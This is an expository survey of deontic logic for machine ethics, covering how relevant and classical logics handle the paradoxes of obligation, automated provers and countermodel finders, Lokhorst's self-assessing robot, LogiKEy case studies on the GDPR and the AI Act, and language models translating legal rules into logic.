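Truthmaker semantics validates free choice if PA means that every action that exactly complies with A is permitted. Permission to notify John by e-mail or by letter then implies permission to use either method. Permission to open his record does not imply permission to open or publish it, so step 3 fails.

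Anderson's notion of safety and the stricter definition of permission in dynamic logic also validate free choice. Anderson's does so even over R, because (A ∨ B) → e implies A → e. But under both, permission to open a record implies permission to open and publish it, which is the fault Lokhorst illustrated with the glass of water and the bomb. Exact compliance avoids this fault, because opening the record and publishing it is not an exact way of opening it.

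Strong relevance excludes the free choice principle P(p ∨ q) → Pp, because q occurs in it only as an antecedent part. A designer using any of these logics can avoid the question by writing separate permissions for e-mail and letters.

### The paradoxes compared

"Yes" in the table means the inference is valid. Most people expect free choice to hold, but each of the other inferences is unwelcome to somebody. The strong relevance column assumes a system that keeps inheritance, and the last column applies Fine's two conditions for commands and the matching account of permission. In the first row, the conditional is ⊃ in SDL and → elsewhere.

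| Inference | SDL | R.D | Strong relevance | Exact compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: from O¬A to O(if A then B) | yes | no | no | no condition for → |
| Prior with "or": from O¬A to O(¬A ∨ B) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ross: from OA to O(A ∨ B) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Good Samaritan: from O(A ∧ B) to OA | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Good Samaritan as a ban: from O¬A to O¬(A ∧ B) | yes | yes | no | no |
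| Epistemic obligation: from OKA to OA, if "KA implies A" is a theorem | yes | yes | yes | no condition for K |
| Free choice: from P(A ∨ B) to PA | no | no | no | yes |

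## Checking a machine's norms by automated reasoning

Van den Hoven and Lokhorst hoped in 2002 that a theorem prover would one day answer questions about norms written in DEAL. A theorem prover can show that a formula follows from a norm set. A countermodel finder can show that it does not, by producing a model, or a table of values, in which the whole norm set holds and the formula fails. A designer needs both, because a prover that has found no proof after an hour might still find one if it ran longer.

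Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, divide the work roughly like this:

| Question | Program |
|---|---|
| Does this obligation follow from the rules? | prover |
| If not, why not? | finder |
| Are the rules consistent? | finder |
| If not, which of them clash? | prover |
| Does a planned action comply with the rules? | prover |
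| If not, why not? | finder |

### One norm set under two logics

Suppose an agent manages a hospital's archive under two norms, and one file meets the conditions of both:

1. If the file has expired, the agent ought to delete it: x → Od.
2. If the file is under a legal hold, the agent ought not to delete it: h → O¬d.
3. The file has expired: x.
4. The file is under a legal hold: h.

The designer asks whether the agent ought to wipe the whole archive (Ow).

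In SDL, with ⊃ for →, a model finder given only the two norms returns a model, for instance one in which the file has not expired and the agent leaves it alone, so the rules seem not to conflict. When the two facts are added, there is no model. A designer who checks the rules before the system has any data should therefore look for a model in which the conditions of all the norms are met at once.

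Most classical provers work by refutation, adding the negation of the query to the premises and looking for a contradiction. Here the premises are already contradictory, because they yield both Od and O¬d, and Od implies ¬O¬d by axiom D. The prover therefore proves Ow, and would prove any other query too. The proof is still useful because it lists the premises used, which are the two norms that clash.

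In R.D, the relevant system with aggregation, inheritance and D, the prover still derives Od and O¬d. It finds no proof of Ow, and a model finder can show that none exists by finding a countermodel. The countermodel uses the three-valued tables of RM3 and gives OA the same value as A. Of the 81 possible assignments to the four letters, one gives x, h and d the value 0 and w the value −1. On this assignment, all four premises hold and Ow fails.

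With a relevant base, the usual consistency check of looking for a model can't detect clashes. If every letter has the value 0 in RM3, every formula has the value 0 and holds, so every norm set has a model. The prover has to look for pairs such as Od and O¬d instead. The principles of R.D are all valid in SDL when → is read as ⊃, so a norm set with an SDL model yields no contradiction in R.D either. A designer could therefore use SDL to find clashes and R.D to draw conclusions until somebody repairs the rules.

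### Provers and tables for relevant logics

Lokhorst used a classical prover, William McCune's Prover9, for relevant logics by giving it statements about what is provable instead of the formulas themselves. In his notation, P(i(x,y)) means "it is provable that x implies y", and modus ponens becomes the statement that if P(x) and P(i(x,y)), then P(y). Prover9 reasons classically about these statements, but this does not add classical inferences to the relevant logic. If a norm set implies both A and ¬A, Prover9 treats these as two separate facts about provability, not as a contradiction.

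He used McCune's Mace4 and John Slaney's MaGIC (Matrix Generator for Implication Connectives) to find countermodels. MaGIC generates finite tables of values for the connectives and keeps those in which the axioms hold and a chosen formula fails. Several results about relevant deontic logic depend on it, including the result that Mally's principles do not collapse over R, which uses a six-valued table MaGIC found, and the result that aggregation needs a separate axiom in the part of Anderson's system without negation.

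### A robot that chooses its own logic

In 2011 Lokhorst sketched a robot that uses these programs to judge its own principles of reasoning. An ethical robot needs a list of things to do and not to do, but the list may be inconsistent, incomplete or otherwise unsatisfactory, depending partly on the logic. Lokhorst therefore thought that a robot should be able to examine its moral reasoning as well as carry it out, either during design or after deployment.

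The robot has nine modules. Seven contain a logic each, and the robot can switch them on and off. The eighth contains Mally's five principles from 1926, with the arrow taken from whichever logic is on. The ninth, called Meta, judges the combination by four formulas:

- A → OA, "whatever is the case is obligatory", should not be a theorem.
- OA → A, "whatever is obligatory is the case", should not be a theorem.
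- O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB) should not be a theorem, because an agent can have a duty to do one of two things without a duty to do either in particular.
- Axiom D, OA → ¬O¬A, should be a theorem.

For each formula, Meta runs a prover and a finder at the same time until one of them succeeds. It rejects a logic as soon as any formula gives the wrong result, and accepts it once all four give the right one. Until either happens, the logic remains undecided.

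Lokhorst confined himself to ideas available around 1930. The logics include a very weak system of strict implication, the infinite-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz (now popular in fuzzy logic) and intuitionistic logic. The other four are R and three extensions of it. RM adds the mingle axiom A → (A → A), RM3 is the logic of the three-valued tables, and KR adds (A ∧ ¬A) → B. "Yes" in the table means that the formula is a theorem:

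| Logic | A → OA | OA → A | O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB) | D | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Intuitionistic | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| R | no | no | no | no | no |
| RM | no | no | yes | no | no |
| RM3 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| KR | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Prover9 dealt with strict implication quickly. It took several hours to prove the first two formulas for Łukasiewicz's logic, and the proofs are about a hundred lines long. Most of the remaining cases were easy, although one refutation in intuitionistic logic required some human ingenuity.

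KR came out best, but it is a poor choice because its extra axiom makes a contradiction imply everything. It therefore lacks variable sharing, and deontic explosion returns. If the archive's agent used KR, a single file that had expired and was under a legal hold would oblige it to wipe the archive. The robot's four tests cannot detect this problem because none of them involves a conflict.

Lokhorst mentions a test that would have given a different result. It requires a logic to have no "is-ought fallacies", which are theorems of the form A → OB or A → ¬OB where A and B contain neither O nor Mally's constant U. KR fails because (p ∧ ¬p) → Oq is one of its theorems. According to Lokhorst, R is the only logic on the list that provably passes, but he doubts that the computer could prove this.

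The table also shows that R fails only because D is missing, so adding D to R and Mally's principles would give a better system. The robot cannot adopt it because its deontic module is fixed. Everything provable in this new system is also provable in KR with Mally's principles, because KR contains R and already yields D. The three unwanted formulas are not theorems of the larger system, so they are not theorems of the new one either. The RM3 values for the archive show that explosion does not return. Mally's principles also hold under those values if U is 0.

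Even this system has a fault that the four tests don't detect. Over R, Mally's principles and D together imply OOA → A, so facts follow from norms, as they do in Anderson's system with D. KR has the same theorem. A robot that selects its logic by checking a list of formulas can miss any fault the list doesn't cover, and people still have to write the list. Lokhorst calls the design a proof of concept and says that a full meta-ethical robot is a long way off.

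### The computational price of relevance

Meta may never reach an answer about R or KR, because neither logic is decidable. No mechanical method can determine for every formula whether it is a theorem of R, and the same holds for KR, whereas SDL is decidable. Alasdair Urquhart proved the result for R in 1984, with a construction from projective geometry. Lokhorst notes that failing to reach an answer would be fatal for a robot on the battlefield or in a hospital, although it did not happen in his tests.

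Undecidability also limits what a finder can do, because some formulas that are not theorems of R have no finite table that refutes them. If every non-theorem had such a table, one could run a prover and MaGIC side by side, as Meta does, and one of them would always succeed eventually. That would be a method for deciding R, which Urquhart showed to be impossible.

Adding O to R does not make the logic decidable. Deleting every O from a theorem of R.D leaves a theorem of R, because aggregation, inheritance and D become trivial when OA just means A. A formula without O is therefore a theorem of R.D only if it is a theorem of R, so a method for deciding R.D would also decide R. The same argument applies to Goble's four systems.

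Large parts of R are decidable, including the part whose only connective is →, as Saul Kripke showed in 1959. If neither A nor B contains an arrow, four-valued truth tables settle whether A → B is a theorem. They can therefore be used to check whether one obligation follows from several others by aggregation and inheritance, a common question about norms, as long as the obligations contain no conditionals. However, Urquhart later showed that the worst-case time to decide formulas with only → and ∧ grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

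The weaker logics RW and B are decidable, which makes them attractive for a machine that has to answer within a set time. But somebody would still have to show that they remain decidable when O is added.

An undecidable logic can still be useful in practice. Engineers use provers every day for first-order logic, which is also undecidable. A hospital can run its checks before the system goes into operation and have someone review the rules by hand when the prover gives no answer. But an agent that must work out, while running unattended, whether it may delete a file needs a more predictable method.

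### LogiKEy

Writing a good prover for each new deontic logic takes a long time. The framework LogiKEy, which Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre developed, avoids this work by translating the logics into classical higher-order logic, for which good provers already exist. In higher-order logic, one can talk about functions and properties as well as things. The main tool is the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Its component Sledgehammer passes a problem to several automatic provers, and another component, Nitpick, searches for models.

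The translation turns each formula into a property of possible worlds. For SDL, OA holds at a world if A is true at all of that world's ideal worlds. Requiring every world to have an ideal world then makes axiom D provable. The user still writes O and does not see the translation. LogiKEy has separate layers for the logic, the rules written in it and the application they govern, so a designer can replace the logic and test the same rules again.

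By 2019 the encoded logics were:

- the usual normal modal logics, including SDL;
- Åqvist's system E, a two-place logic of obligation based on a ranking of worlds;
- Carmo and Jones's logic with ideal and actual obligations;
- two operations of input/output logic, as a first experiment. Input/output logic treats norms as pairs of a condition and a result, which are neither true nor false.

There is no relevant logic among them. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) presents LogiKEy as a method for teaching logic.

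The code for E takes about 30 lines, and there is a proof that a formula is valid in E if and only if its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Using this code, the provers confirmed that if the ranking is transitive, O(B | A) and ¬O(¬C | A) imply O(B | A ∧ C). Nitpick found a model in which this principle holds although the ranking is not transitive, so the principle does not imply transitivity.

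The best illustration of exchanging logics is a case study on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data. The norms and the fact are:

1. Personal data ought to be processed lawfully.
2. If somebody has processed them unlawfully, they ought to be erased.
3. If the data are processed lawfully, they ought to be kept.
4. Somebody has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

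The third norm is not in the GDPR. It stands for an agreement between a company and a customer. The set has the same structure as the hospital's norms about leaks and breach notices. Benzmüller and colleagues put three questions to it in SDL and in E:

| Question | SDL | E |
|---|---|---|
| Do the norms and the fact have a model? | Nitpick finds none | Nitpick finds one |
| Does a contradiction follow? | yes, with a proof within milliseconds | the provers run out of time |
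| Ought somebody to kill Mary? | yes | no, Nitpick finds a countermodel |

The model in the first row proves that the set implies no contradiction in E, because a set with a model in E can't imply one. The time-out in the middle row proves nothing by itself. In E, then, the programs can reason about a broken norm without reaching a contradiction, at least in this simple example, which Benzmüller and colleagues encoded by hand. They report no query in E about whether to erase Peter's data, which is what the company would want to know, so the study doesn't show that E gives useful instructions. E lacks factual detachment, so the unlawful processing does not yield a duty to erase the data. As with the hospital's leak, the unwanted duty remains: given that the GDPR protects Peter's data, they ought to be kept.

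If → replaced ⊃, the SDL version over R.D would no longer imply that somebody ought to kill Mary. But if the data count as protected in the ideal cases too, it would still imply that the company ought both to erase the data and to keep them.

A relevant logic can be encoded in LogiKEy. The three-place models of R define → and ¬ by conditions on points, and these conditions translate into higher-order logic in the same way as the ranking in E. The translation must be restricted to properties that persist as information grows, since otherwise even A → A could fail. Nitpick might cause more trouble, because it looks only for finite models and some non-theorems of R have no finite countermodel. A student project on a temporal stit logic had a similar problem when the model finder gave no answers because that logic requires infinite models.

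A second case study formalises an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. It uses an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic, and the provers helped find and repair minor faults in the argument. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) reports that SDL in LogiKEy could represent Article 5 of that law, on prohibited AI systems, and that both Sledgehammer and Nitpick reasoned with it correctly. SDL is best suited to lists of prohibitions that do not also regulate what happens after a breach.

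### Language models as translators

Someone still has to turn the rules into formulas. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, mention anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder encodes four or five pages of law a day. They had language models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic. In this logic, a rule such as "if there is a complaint, the supplier ought not to close it" applies by default, but a ranking can let another rule override it, such as one permitting closure with the customer's consent. If two applicable rules conflict and neither outranks the other, neither conclusion follows. In the archive example, the agent would then have neither a derived duty to delete the file nor one to keep it.

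The test covered 22 passages, for which experts had already written 52 rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained further on 44 other passages, produced 45 rules in one of the best set-ups. Of these, 36 matched an expert rule in both condition and conclusion, which is 80 per cent of the model's rules and 69 per cent of the experts'. The models always classified rules correctly as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. Most of the difficulty was in getting the conditions right and naming things consistently.

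It is hard to tell how good 69 per cent is. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of about 3 per cent of the rules. After settling on a common vocabulary, they agreed on 26 to 53 per cent. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be other reasonable readings, and a prover cannot determine which reading is right.

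Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, connected language models to LogiKEy and varied the logic. Each of their 103 cases has a premise, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to lead from one to the other. In one case, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. The system works in four steps:

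1. A language model translates the three texts into formulas of the chosen logic.
2. Isabelle checks the syntax and whether the premises contradict each other.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If that fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The logics were first-order logic, SDL, E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. GPT-4o with SDL did best, with a verified explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67 per cent). Both GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did poorly overall with first-order logic, although first-order logic did best on commonsense cases and led to fewer syntax errors. Both models are several generations old, so the comparison between logics is more interesting than the absolute numbers.

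Even that comparison needs care, because the system may change the explanation until the proof works. In the fever case, GPT-4o with SDL added a sentence saying, in effect, that you ought to give the treatment if the benefit matters most and the reason against it no longer counts. That sentence makes the proof easy, but it contains most of the moral conclusion. A high success rate therefore shows only that a model can supply what a proof lacks in a given logic, and the added norm may still be wrong.

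The check for contradictions in step 2 is necessary because the logics are classical. Without it, a model that contradicted itself in the explanation could "prove" any conclusion. A relevant logic would prevent this without a separate check, and would be worth trying in a system that gets its premises from a language model.

Other projects use the programming language Prolog. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a language model identify who does what in a traffic rule, fill in the unstated circumstances, map the result to logical predicates and then write the program. Obligation, prohibition and permission are ordinary predicates in the program. Prolog has no built-in rules relating them, so even the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" needs an explicit rule.

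### Agents trained under norms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adds norms to this process. It starts from Expected Act Utilitarianism, a stit logic for agents that act under uncertainty, and expresses the agent's mission in a probabilistic temporal logic. The training method changes the agent's behaviour step by step to gain more reward while taking the norms into account. It does not yet deal with conflicts between norms. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) combines learning with formal argumentation, in which arguments for and against a conclusion attack each other and a procedure determines which survive.

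The logics described in these 2025 and 2026 projects rely on classical logic, defeasible rules or argumentation, and none uses relevant implication. In 2006 Cheng proposed basing legal information systems on strong relevant logic, and Lokhorst's robot was only a sketch.

Basing the deontic logic on relevant rather than classical implication would make less difference for trained agents than for theorem provers, because no behaviour can satisfy two conflicting norms, whatever the logic. The training method needs a ranking of the norms or a penalty for breaking each one.
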